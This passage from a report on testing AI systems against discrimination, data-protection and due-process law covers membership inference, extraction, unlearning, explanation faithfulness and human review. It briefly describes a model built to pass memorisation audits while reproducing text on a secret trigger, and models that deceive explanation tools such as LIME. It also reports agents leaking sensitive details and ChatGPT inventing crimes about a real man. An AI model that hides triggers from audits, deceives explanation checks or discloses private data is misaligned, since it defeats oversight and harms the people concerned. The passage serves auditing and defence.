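The third step of a US disparate-impact case can itself become an executable evaluation. Developers can usually build several models that predict about equally well but make different mistakes, so one of them may have a smaller disparity at no real cost. A search for it has five stages:

1. Choose a measure of business performance and the smallest loss that would matter.
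2. Choose a measure of disparity and the groups to compare.
3. Build alternatives by changing the input data, the training method or the cut-off for approval.
4. Measure performance and disparity for each model on data not used to build it.
5. Check the best candidate on another fresh set of data, because the best of several hundred models may have won by luck.

The next table shows what an invented lender might find. The default rate is the proportion of approved loans that borrowers fail to repay.

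| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Impact ratio | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 60% | 39% | 0.65 | 4.0% |
| Without postcode | 59% | 44% | 0.75 | 4.0% |
| With records of rent payments | 60% | 49% | 0.82 | 4.1% |
| With a lower cut-off | 65% | 60% | 0.92 | 6.0% |

The model without postcodes is a strong alternative because it has the same default rate and a smaller gap, so the lender would struggle to explain why it needs postcodes. Its ratio is still below 0.8, but that doesn't matter here because the question is whether the lender could do better. The model with the lower cut-off has the smallest gap but produces 50% more defaults per approved loan, which a lender could reasonably refuse.

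The model with rent records is the difficult case because its impact ratio passes the four-fifths rule, but its default rate is 0.1 percentage points higher than the current model's, and the records may cost money. The lender can reject this model if "equally effective" means identical performance, but probably can't if the term allows small differences. The search provides the figures, but a court or regulator has to decide how large a difference is acceptable.

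Whoever sets the tolerance also needs to consider who can run the search. The lender has the data, the code and the staff, while a rejected applicant usually has none of them. The Office of Legal Counsel would require claimants to produce specific evidence of an alternative that works as well, which would be very difficult without access to the model. Lenders also have less incentive to search now, because the CFPB's new rule removed the test in Regulation B's official commentary of whether a lender could meet its business need by means with less disparate impact.

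The same search could help a court in the EU. A duty-holder that relies on justification has to show that its method is necessary, and a model with equal accuracy and a smaller disparity would be good evidence that it isn't. The Swedish benefits agency defended its model as more accurate than random selection. Comparing it with other models would have been a more demanding test of whether so many of the checks had to fall on women and people with a foreign background.

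### The data needed to find bias

All of these tests require knowing who belongs to each group, except where a rule names the group itself. Deleting ethnicity from a model's inputs doesn't make the model neutral, because postcodes, names and work histories can act as proxies for it. But if the organisation has also deleted ethnicity from its records, it can no longer measure how the model affects each ethnic group.

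Discrimination is harder to test for on some characteristics than on others. Sex and age are ordinary personal data under the GDPR, so an organisation with a legal basis can test for differences between men and women. Ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation are special categories, which organisations may process only under narrow exceptions. Similarly, US federal rules generally prevent lenders from asking about race except for mortgages. Lenders often estimate race from surnames and addresses, and errors in those estimates can hide or exaggerate a disparity.

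To test a credit model by ethnicity under Article 4a of the amended AI Act, a bank would first have to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It would often have a good argument, because synthetic data can show whether a model reacts to a changed name or postcode but not, for example, how often the bank refuses its actual Roma applicants.

The safeguards could make outside testing harder. Under the original permission in Article 10(5), the provider had to restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it had corrected the bias or the retention period had ended. These protections are sensible because a leak could do serious damage, but early deletion makes the test harder for others to repeat. A bank that relies on Article 4a should therefore at least keep its code, its group totals and a record of why it needed the data.

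Article 4a is also only a permission, so it doesn't require a bank to ask customers about their ethnicity, and customers may refuse to answer. If those who refuse differ from those who agree, the test will misjudge the disparity. Testers can avoid some of these problems by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in a protected characteristic. Researchers also use this method on language models, but its status as evidence in EU courts is disputed.

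The new article also does not help the people who bring claims. In *Kelly* and *Meister*, the Court of Justice held that rejected applicants had no right to see information about the other candidates, although in *Meister* it added that an employer's refusal to disclose any information could count against it.

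## What about data protection can be tested?

Measuring discrimination often requires an organisation to hold more sensitive data, even though the GDPR generally pushes it to hold less. Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the principles for any use of personal data. As the table shows, a test can reveal a good deal about whether an organisation follows some of these principles, but very little about whether it follows others.

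| Principle | What a test can measure | What depends on documents or judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Whether an attacker can get personal data out of a system | Whether the safeguards suit the risk |
| Data minimisation | Whether the system works as well with less personal data | What the system is for, and how much loss of performance is acceptable |
| Storage limitation | Whether data past their deletion date remain in databases, backups or a model | Whether the organisation had a good reason for the retention period |
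| Accuracy | How often the system makes false statements about people whose details the tester can check | Whether the organisation took reasonable steps to correct them |
| Purpose limitation | Very little, although access logs may reveal an unexpected use | What purpose the organisation specified when it collected the data |
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | Very little, although a test can show whether a less intrusive method would work | The legal basis, the balance of interests and the notices to the people affected |

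Under the principle of accountability, the organisation must also be able to demonstrate that it follows the others.

### When a model counts as anonymous

An organisation that trains a model on personal data must follow these principles during training. They apply to the finished model only if it still contains personal data, because the GDPR does not cover anonymous information.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person in the training data: that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model, and that someone could obtain it by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident. Authorities have to consider all the means that the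 organisation or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. A model that anyone can download therefore needs tougher testing than one that only a company's employees can use.

Some models fail by design. If a developer tunes a model to imitate one person's voice, the model necessarily contains information about that person.

The EDPB sets no figure for "insignificant" and warns that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks in that test. Authorities should also examine documents, including records of where the training data came from, any DPIA, and reports on who tested the model and how. If an organisation can't show that it took effective steps to make the model anonymous, the authority can find a breach of accountability without extracting anyone's data.

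Whether a company may keep using a model it trained unlawfully can depend on whether the model is anonymous. The EDPB considers that if the company then makes the model anonymous, and running it involves no personal data, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation. This gives developers a strong incentive to claim anonymity, so authorities have a strong reason to look closely at the tests behind the claim.

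### Extraction

In an extraction test, the tester tries to make a model reproduce its training data, usually by entering the beginning of a passage from that data and checking whether the model continues it word for word. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) cites an extraction attack in which researchers obtained people's names and addresses from GPT-2, an early language model. It also notes that a test for exact matches misses imperfect copies. Such a test would miss an address with one abbreviation changed, even though the address would still reveal where someone lives.

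A correct continuation doesn't prove memorisation, because a good language model can often predict text it has never seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how often this happens with OLMo 2 32B, a model whose training data are public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data and 5,000 from entries dated after training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens (words or parts of words) from each passage and checked whether its next ten tokens matched the original. The model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones. When they required a match of 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%.

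Long matches are therefore much better evidence, but many identifying details are short. If a model produces someone's work email address, it may have memorised the address or just combined a name with a company's domain. The tester needs a set of comparable addresses that were not in the training data. Cooper and colleagues turn this comparison into a formal test. The tester calculates how likely the model is to produce each item, and then works out:

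*p* = (1 + number of unseen items that score at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

Here *N* is the number of unseen items. If four out of 999 score at least as high as the suspect address, *p* is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, so ordinary prediction is an unlikely explanation. With only 99 unseen items, *p* can't be below 1%. The less closely the two sets match, the less reliable the method is. A high *p* doesn't show that any data has been removed from the model.

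A model can also memorise text that nobody could realistically extract from it. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author, and concluded that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of the novel. But only 12.3% of the book consisted of text that the model would almost certainly reproduce exactly within 100,000 attempts. The memorised passages it was least likely to reproduce could take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, or nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts a second. Because bestsellers are widely quoted online, these figures probably overstate how much a model memorises about an ordinary person.

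The EDPB's reference to reasonable means suggests that a model might still count as anonymous if extracting the personal data it has memorised would take an unrealistic number of attempts. That conclusion would be safer for a model available only through a company's own interface, because anyone with a copy of the model can try methods other than repeated prompting. The EDPB expects authorities to consider such direct access.

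### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The answer can reveal something sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a patient's record was in the training data learns that the patient has HIV.

One of the strongest methods is the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), which works in four steps:

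1. Train many reference models on random samples of similar data, so that some include the record and others don't.
2. Measure how well each model predicts the record.
3. Estimate the usual range of results for models that saw the record and for those that didn't.
4. Measure the target model's result and calculate which range it fits better.

Testers often summarise the results as an average, such as accuracy or AUC. AUC is the probability that the test ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Averages can hide serious risks to a few people. Suppose half the records in a test are members. One attack identifies 10% of the members with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else. Another is slightly better than a coin toss for every record. Both could be right 52.5% of the time, but only the first reveals with certainty that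 particular people's records were in the training data.

The true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate shows the difference. It measures the share of members the attack correctly identifies when it wrongly flags only, say, 1% of non-members. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) credits the 2022 paper that introduced LiRA with establishing this measure. The measure fits the EDPB's standard much better than an average does, because the standard requires the risk to be insignificant for each person.

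Even strong attacks have had limited success against large language models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7 under typical training conditions. It rose to 0.797 when one model was trained on the same data ten times, so a small model trained repeatedly on a hospital's records could be more vulnerable to these attacks.

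Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, gave the tester an advantage no outsider would have. They repeated a stage of OLMo 2 1B's training and inserted one document from each of 7,814 closely matched pairs, chosen by coin toss. The model's developer had already released a version trained on otherwise identical data, which served as a perfect reference. For new documents the model saw once, the AUC was 0.767, but at a 1% false-positive rate the main test caught only 3.8% of members. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of document raised this to 31.4%.

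The effect of a 1% false-positive rate depends on how many candidates are really members. The following calculation applies the main test's rates to 100,000 documents.

| Share that are members | Members caught | Non-members wrongly flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |
| 10% | 380 | 900 | 30% |
| 1% | 38 | 990 | 4% |

Many published evaluations assume the first row. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) tested LiRA on models trained on images and purchase records, and found that its precision often fell substantially when no more than 10% of candidates were members. At very low false-positive rates, the set of records LiRA flagged also changed a lot when the model was retrained. An organisation therefore can't rely on one run to find the people who need extra protection.

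Some high scores in earlier research came from badly chosen comparisons. If all the members date from before 2023 and all the non-members from after it, an attack can succeed by recognising the date. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) raises this problem for evidence in court. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) matched members and non-members on vocabulary and, where they could, on date and quality. A simple classifier given only the words, without access to the model, then did no better than chance. The best of 18 attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68. When the team deliberately mismatched the two groups, some scores changed by up to 0.42.

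The evidence is much stronger for collections. Banaei and colleagues calculated that 13 matched pairs would be enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, at the conventional 5% significance level. Using an earlier published version of the model as the reference, which is more widely available, would require 87 pairs. A data protection authority might therefore be able to show that a developer had used a clinic's files, even if it couldn't prove that any one patient's file was among them. The authority would need comparable files that the developer had definitely not used.

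A membership test can't replace an extraction test. In one experiment by Hayes and colleagues, 713 of the 1,000 records that LiRA ranked highest were in the training data, but even the easiest to extract would have taken about 230,000 attempts. Standard audits can also miss text that can be extracted. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) built a release that passed such audits but reproduced a text word for word in response to a secret trigger. This required control over training and serving, so it is mainly a concern when an authority doesn't trust the developer.

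### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any such attack could achieve, including attacks nobody has invented yet. The developer adds random noise during training, so that adding or removing one record changes the probability of any outcome only slightly. Two numbers describe the guarantee. The main one is ε (epsilon), and a lower value means stronger privacy. The other, δ (delta), is a small allowance for exceptions. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, give the resulting limit on membership inference:

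true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

With ε = 1, δ close to zero and a false-positive rate of 1%, an attack can identify at most about 2.7% of members. With ε = 4, the limit is nearly 55%. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the formula gives a limit far above 100% and guarantees nothing useful.

A model with ε = 8 may still be hard to attack. The guarantee assumes an attacker who knows almost everything except whether the record is in the training data, and *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) explains why realistic attackers, who know less, may do much worse. But a developer with a high ε has to rely on attack results, which have the weaknesses described above.

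The formula also lets a tester check a developer's claim. If an attack correctly identifies 5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and δ is close to zero, the true ε must be at least ln(5), or about 1.6. A claim of ε = 1 would then be false, provided the tester had run enough trials to rule out chance. These checks matter because the software often has errors. Cebere and colleagues examined 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations that affected their privacy guarantees.

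A buyer should also ask what counts as one record. If the guarantee covers a single hospital visit and a patient has made eight visits, a guarantee of ε = 1 per visit can weaken to ε = 8 for the patient. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help buyers assess vendors' claims, and gives the example of a promise that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database.

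### Erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right, under certain conditions, to have their data erased. An organisation can delete a person's record from a database, and a tester can check that it is gone, but a model has no separate record to delete. The most reliable solution is to retrain the model without the person's data, which can be extremely expensive if the model is large. Developers have therefore turned to "machine unlearning", which changes the existing model instead.

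A common benchmark, TOFU, uses invented authors, so a model can't have learned about them elsewhere. Researchers train a model on facts about these authors, try to remove some authors with an unlearning method, and ask about those authors again. Most evaluations count the method as successful if the model no longer gives the right answers. *Position* (2026), a paper on misuse of "machine unlearning", objects that this measures suppression. The proper comparison is with a model trained from scratch without the deleted data. A model that refuses every question about an author would score well on the benchmark, but a retrained model would probably guess, as it would about any unfamiliar person.

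Experiments show that suppressed information can return. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) applied unlearning on the TOFU benchmark until the model stopped producing the target words, then found that brief training on harmless text brought them back. Text with a similar sentence structure restored far more than text on the same topic. In one case, same-topic text restored nothing, while similarly structured text brought the words back after only a few updates. In that case, a tester who had tried only same-topic text would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

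A model can retain recoverable traces of deleted data even when its outputs look clean, so *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) recommends checking whether its internal representations match those of a model retrained without that data. This requires access to the model and a retrained version, but a developer who could easily retrain would have little need for unlearning. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) tested a less demanding measure of how accessible the information still is. One version correlated at 0.71 with how much the models later recovered, but it couldn't identify which facts would return. That makes it useful for choosing between unlearning methods, but not for someone who asked a company to delete a particular fact.

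Whether suppression is good enough depends partly on who has the model. If a company keeps it on its own servers, a reliable filter may prevent the public from seeing the information. But anyone who can download the model can retrain it, which may undo the suppression. The EDPB notes that measures on outputs may make queries less revealing without reducing the risk of extraction by someone with direct access to the model.

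### False statements about named people

Personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The privacy organisation noyb has relied on this principle in complaints against OpenAI. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian authority that ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it couldn't correct the error. In March 2025 it complained to the Norwegian authority on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had described as convicted of murdering two of his children. The crime was invented, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town.

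Nobody could have found that statement by searching the training data, because the model had made it up. Data protection law may still apply, since the EDPB accepts that statistical inference can make personal data obtained from a model inaccurate.

A tester can investigate a person's complaint by asking the model about them in many different ways, having them check the answers, and repeating the test after the company says it has fixed the problem. If 300 independent answers contain no false statement, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate of answers with false statements is below 1%, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. This applies only to questions like those in the test, and the result can change when the company updates the model or connects it to a search engine.

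General tests of factual accuracy are a poor substitute because they mostly cover subjects with public answers, while the Norwegian complainant was a private individual. To measure how often a model invents things about private people, a tester would have to collect correct information about them, which creates another data protection problem. The GDPR requires companies to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data and doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so an authority needs the company's record of how it handled a complaint as well as the test results.

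### Testing whether less data would do

In *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, Biega, Potash and colleagues (2020) tested data minimisation experimentally on recommendation systems. They tied necessity to performance by reducing the data about each user and measuring how much worse the recommendations became. If performance barely changes, the organisation will struggle to argue that it needed the data that was removed.

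They found that the loss in performance might not be substantial, but that it could affect some users much more than others. It therefore matters whether accuracy is averaged across everyone or within each group. Suppose a benefits agency cuts its model from 40 pieces of information per applicant to 12, and overall accuracy falls from 80% to 79%. That small drop suggests the agency doesn't need the other 28, but if accuracy for disabled applicants fell from 80% to 65%, removing the data would create a problem under equality law.

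The test also takes the organisation's purpose as given. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that companies tend to define purposes broadly, such as "improving services". Almost any data could help with that, so a company could pass the test by choosing a vague purpose. An authority would first have to reject the purpose as too vague, which it can do without testing the system.

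### AI agents and contextual integrity

AI agents, which carry out tasks using websites and other software, can be tested against a narrower purpose, which is the task the user has set. An agent booking a dental appointment may need to read the user's calendar and share their name, but it doesn't need to mention their divorce hearing that same morning.

*AgentDAM* (2025) introduced a benchmark for this on simulated websites. An agent passes if it uses potentially sensitive information only where the task requires it. The agents sometimes disclosed irrelevant sensitive details even when the task was simple and nobody was trying to trick them. The agents tested are now well out of date, but the test can be rerun on newer ones.

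An agent can also breach the principle without disclosing anything, because consulting personal data counts as processing under the GDPR. *PrivacySkills* (2026) therefore tests whether agents avoid opening personal data they don't need. Its people and records are all fictional, so researchers can test sensitive situations without putting anyone at risk. *ToolMinimize* (2026) addresses the next stage by auditing the requests an agent sends to other software and rewriting them to reveal less.

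Someone still has to decide what information each task needs, and ordinary instructions often don't specify this. Booking a flight may require a passport number, but comparing prices doesn't, and a user might ask for both in one sentence. An agent may have to look at some data before it can tell whether they are relevant. People who build a benchmark label the necessary information in advance, so its score partly measures agreement with their labels.

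Several benchmarks base such judgements on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type it is and on what conditions the sender shares it. For example, a patient can tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor shouldn't pass that information to the patient's employer. A benchmark can therefore keep the information constant and change the recipient to test whether a model applies the norm or just reacts to medical words.

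In one of these benchmarks, ConfAIde (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 revealed private information 39% of the time in contexts where people would not, and ChatGPT did so 57% of the time. Both figures are for models from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models.

Social norms also differ from legal duties. Colleagues might think it normal for a manager to tell the team why someone is on sick leave, but the GDPR gives health data special protection. A person may strongly object to a bank reporting a suspicious payment, even when the law requires it. PrivaCI-Bench (Li and colleagues, 2025) brings the test closer to the law by adding legal compliance to contextual integrity. But a result on a written scenario doesn't establish what a particular company was entitled to do with its customers' data.

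### Lawful basis and purpose

Every use of personal data needs a legal basis. Developers often rely on "legitimate interest", which the EDPB says has three conditions. The organisation must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, the processing must be necessary for that interest, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not override it.

A test can help show whether personal data is necessary. A developer could train one model on customers' messages and another on synthetic ones, then compare how well they work. If the model trained on synthetic messages serves the purpose just as well, the EDPB would not consider the customers' messages necessary. The other two conditions depend on facts outside the model, such as what people reasonably expected when they posted something online, whether they knew it was public, and what relationship they had with the developer.

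When a company deploys somebody else's model and the model still contains personal data, the EDPB expects the company to assess whether the developer obtained that data lawfully. The company should look at where the data came from and whether an authority or court has already found an infringement. The company can't learn this by running the model, so it has to get the information from the developer or from public decisions.

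Purpose limitation depends even more on records. The EDPB expects developers to explain, for each stage, what type of model they are building and what they expect it to do, even if they haven't decided on every use. An extraction test might prove that a hospital's chatbot contains patients' letters. To show that the letters were collected for a different purpose, an investigator would need the notice that the hospital gave patients at the time.

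## Can reasons, appeals and human review be tested?

A notice like the hospital's also matters to anyone who wants to challenge a decision, because people can't contest the use of a system they don't know about. Due process has five parts: notice, reasons, a chance to contest the decision, an impartial reviewer with the power to change it, and a remedy if the decision was wrong. For each part, the table shows what an assessor can confirm from documents and what needs a test.

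| Part | What a control can confirm | What a test can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The organisation sends one | How many people receive it and know that they can object |
| Reasons | Every refusal comes with reasons | Whether the reasons are faithful to the model, understandable and useful |
| Chance to contest | An appeal procedure exists | How many people who start an appeal manage to complete it |
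| Reviewer | Someone has the authority to override the system | How often reviewers correct known errors |
| Remedy | The rules allow repayment or a new decision | How long people wait, and whether others affected by the same error benefit |

Canada's directive requires notice and recourse, but an assessor who confirms that a department offers both has completed only the middle column of the table. Das and colleagues describe the Canadian AI register as offering "visibility without contestability", and a system could pass every control in the table and still fit that description.

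### Decisions that nobody can check

The US Constitution entitles people to notice and some kind of hearing when the government takes away a benefit they qualify for. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automation can make both worthless. In Colorado, programmers had written more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system, which applied them to everyone. A claimant could tell a hearing officer about their own circumstances but might have no way to find the faulty rule. Citron proposed that agencies record the facts and rules behind each decision and test their software on hypothetical cases. She would also require hearing officers to explain in detail how far they had relied on the computer.

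A federal court in Texas dealt with a similar problem in 2017. The Houston school district used a company's software to score teachers by the progress of their students' test results, and teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. The company kept its method secret, even from the district. The teachers' expert was given limited access to the software but couldn't reproduce the scores. Each score also depended on data about other teachers' students, so correcting one mistake could change everyone's score.

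The judge allowed the due process claim to go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right, but rejected a separate argument that it was irrational to use the scores at all. The two sides settled later that year, so the court never made a final ruling on due process.

The case suggests a basic test in which an independent person receives the data and the scoring rules and tries to calculate the same score. A match shows that the organisation followed its own rules, although the rules may still be bad. In Houston, this test would have required data on other teachers and their students, so the district would have needed a way to protect their privacy.

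### What EU law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

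A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that its customers made the loan decisions. In case C-634/21 (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had warned of a gap in protection if only the lender were treated as making a decision, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score and the lender wouldn't be able to.

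An analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the Court relied on the German court's statement that a low score led lenders to refuse in almost all cases. Testers can check this for any lender, most simply by measuring the proportion of people with low scores whom it refuses, but a careful loan officer might have refused the same people without seeing a score. A better test gives two groups of loan officers identical files with different scores. If 90% refuse when the score is low and 30% when it is high, the score is changing many decisions. The Court didn't set a percentage for "strongly", so a judge would still have to decide whether that is enough.

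The judgment could also weaken the Swedish benefits agency's argument that a human investigator always decides, because a court would have to ask whether the automatic referral itself had a significant effect on the parents.

A second judgment, in case C-203/22, concerns what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of their data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because that would be neither concise nor intelligible. If the company believes the information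 contains trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer can see.

The words "actually applied" make an inaccurate explanation a legal problem as well as a technical one. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that if the result a company reports to a customer differs from the actual profiling result, the company must also explain the discrepancy.

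Article 86 of the AI Act creates a further right, against the deployer. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

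Article 86 of the EU AI Act can apply even when a human made the decision, so it covers some cases that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. But it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right to an explanation, and it doesn't entitle anyone to a review or a new decision.

It is unclear when Article 86 takes practical effect. Article 86 is outside the chapter that contains the postponed high-risk rules, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* shows. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments leave other dates unchanged, so Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the postponement also covers the rules that define an Annex III system as high-risk, so a deployer could argue that Article 86 doesn't cover any system until December 2027.

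The postponed duties include Article 26(11), which requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* records the grace period for that duty. People may therefore have a right to an explanation more than a year before the Act requires anyone to tell them about the system.

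The consumer organisation BEUC wants deployers to provide explanations without waiting for a request. Its *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation is meaningful only if it helps a person recognise a possible breach of their rights and decide whether to complain. This is an advocacy group's interpretation and goes further than the wording of Article 86, but it is consistent with *Dun & Bradstreet*, which ties the explanation to the customer's ability to challenge the decision. Testers can also measure whether an explanation helps people in this way.

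### A reason that is true but useless

Suppose a lender approves anyone who scores at least 50 points. Applicants get 30 points for being over 25, 20 for having no recent default and 10 for having a savings account. A 23-year-old with no default and no savings account scores 20. The lender's letter gives the lack of a savings account as the reason for refusal.

| What the applicant does | Points | Result |
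|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | Refused |
| Opens a savings account | 30 | Refused |
| Waits until they are 26, without an account | 50 | Approved |
| Waits until they are 26 and opens an account | 60 | Approved |

The stated reason is true, because the applicant lost ten points for not having a savings account, but opening one would not get them the loan. Under these rules, a savings account can't change anyone's result, because people over 25 with no recent default pass without one and everyone else fails even with one. The letter doesn't mention the applicant's age, which is the only thing preventing them from getting the loan.

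An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its result. A tester can check this by changing the factor named in the explanation and running the model again, then doing the same for factors the explanation leaves out. In this example, the letter passes if the tester checks whether the points change, but fails if the tester checks whether the decision changes. The decision is the better choice for a legal test because *Dun & Bradstreet* suggests telling people how different data would have changed the result.

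Machine learning models rarely have a table of points, so companies often use a separate method to generate explanations. A popular one, LIME, makes many small changes to a person's data, records how the model responds and fits a simpler model to the responses. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer could exploit this. They built models that discriminated by race on real people's data but applied a harmless rule to the artificial data that LIME creates. The explanations then pointed to the harmless rule.

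Buscemi and colleagues include a check whether a system explains its outputs with a recognised technique of this kind. They label it a test, but a developer could pass it with one of these deceptive models. A tester should therefore compare the explanations with the model's behaviour on realistic cases.

Explanations can also be unfaithful even when nobody is being dishonest. Buscemi and colleagues' list also includes saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly influenced a model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced image models' learned parameters with random numbers. Some methods still produced very similar maps, so those maps couldn't have shown what the models had learned.

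### Do people understand the explanation?

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be incomprehensible. The central passage of *Dun & Bradstreet*, quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, requires the explanation to be in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form". Examining the model can't show whether an explanation meets this requirement, so a company has to test the explanation on people.

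Asking people to use the information in a letter is a better test than asking whether they found it clear, because they may feel sure of something that is wrong. The lender could show its letter to volunteers and ask whether opening a savings account would lead to approval. Many would probably understand every word and still wrongly answer yes.

BEUC's argument suggests another task, in which the tester adds an error to each volunteer's file, such as somebody else's default, and counts how many volunteers notice it from the explanation. A second group should receive the organisation's old letter for comparison, and both groups should include people who read the language less well.

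*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some could see how the model worked, while others saw only its predictions. People who saw a simple, transparent model were better at predicting what it would do. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information to take in. An explanation could therefore pass a test of understanding and still make errors harder to catch, so testing it with one task isn't enough.

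### Does the explanation offer recourse?

Recourse is an action open to a person that would change the decision. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, introduced a way to test for it called recourse verification. It has three steps:

1. List what the person can change, and the limits on each change. People can open an account, for example, but they can't become younger.
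2. Work out every combination of data that the person could reach through those changes.
3. Run the model on each combination. If none leads to approval, the refusal is fixed.

The only change the 23-year-old can make immediately is to open a savings account, so the possible scores are 20 and 30, and both lead to refusal. If the tester counts waiting three years as an action, the applicant has recourse. The list of permitted actions can therefore decide the test result, so the tester should publish the list.

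The method requires only the model's outputs, so an outsider could use it without seeing the code. When Kothari and colleagues applied it to consumer finance data, they found that models can give people fixed refusals that the developers didn't intend. The method works best when each factor has a limited number of values. With many factors or continuous ones, there may be too many combinations to check, and failing to find recourse in a sample doesn't prove that there is none.

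*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues, 2025) examines the reasons that lenders generate with methods such as LIME. It finds that these methods can highlight factors that wouldn't lead to approval if the applicant changed them, and can give reasons even when no change by the applicant would lead to approval. The paper proposes ranking factors by the probability that changing them would lead to approval. The savings account would score zero, so the lender would have no basis for mentioning it as something to improve.

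A failed recourse test doesn't prove a legal breach. Neither Article 86 nor *Dun & Bradstreet* entitles people to a decision they can change, and some fixed refusals are plainly lawful, such as refusing a state pension to someone below the minimum age. Recourse also depends on the model having had the right data. An applicant refused a loan because of someone else's default needs the lender to correct its records, and advice on how to earn more points wouldn't help.

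### Seeding errors to test human review

Courts have already rejected some human review as inadequate. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber had made automated decisions to deactivate some drivers' accounts, because the human involvement was little more than symbolic. A court can reach this conclusion from records and testimony, but an organisation can find out earlier by testing its reviewers with known errors:

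1. Collect closed cases in which experts agree on the right answer.
2. Change the system's output in some of them, so that wrong outputs are mixed with right ones.
3. Give the cases to reviewers with their usual information, workload and deadlines.
4. Count how often they correct the wrong outputs and how often they override the right ones.

Closed cases are safer than live ones, because a planted error that a reviewer missed could otherwise cost someone a benefit. The results give two rates:

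correction rate *c* = wrong outputs that reviewers correct / all wrong outputs

wrongful override rate *w* = right outputs that reviewers override / all right outputs

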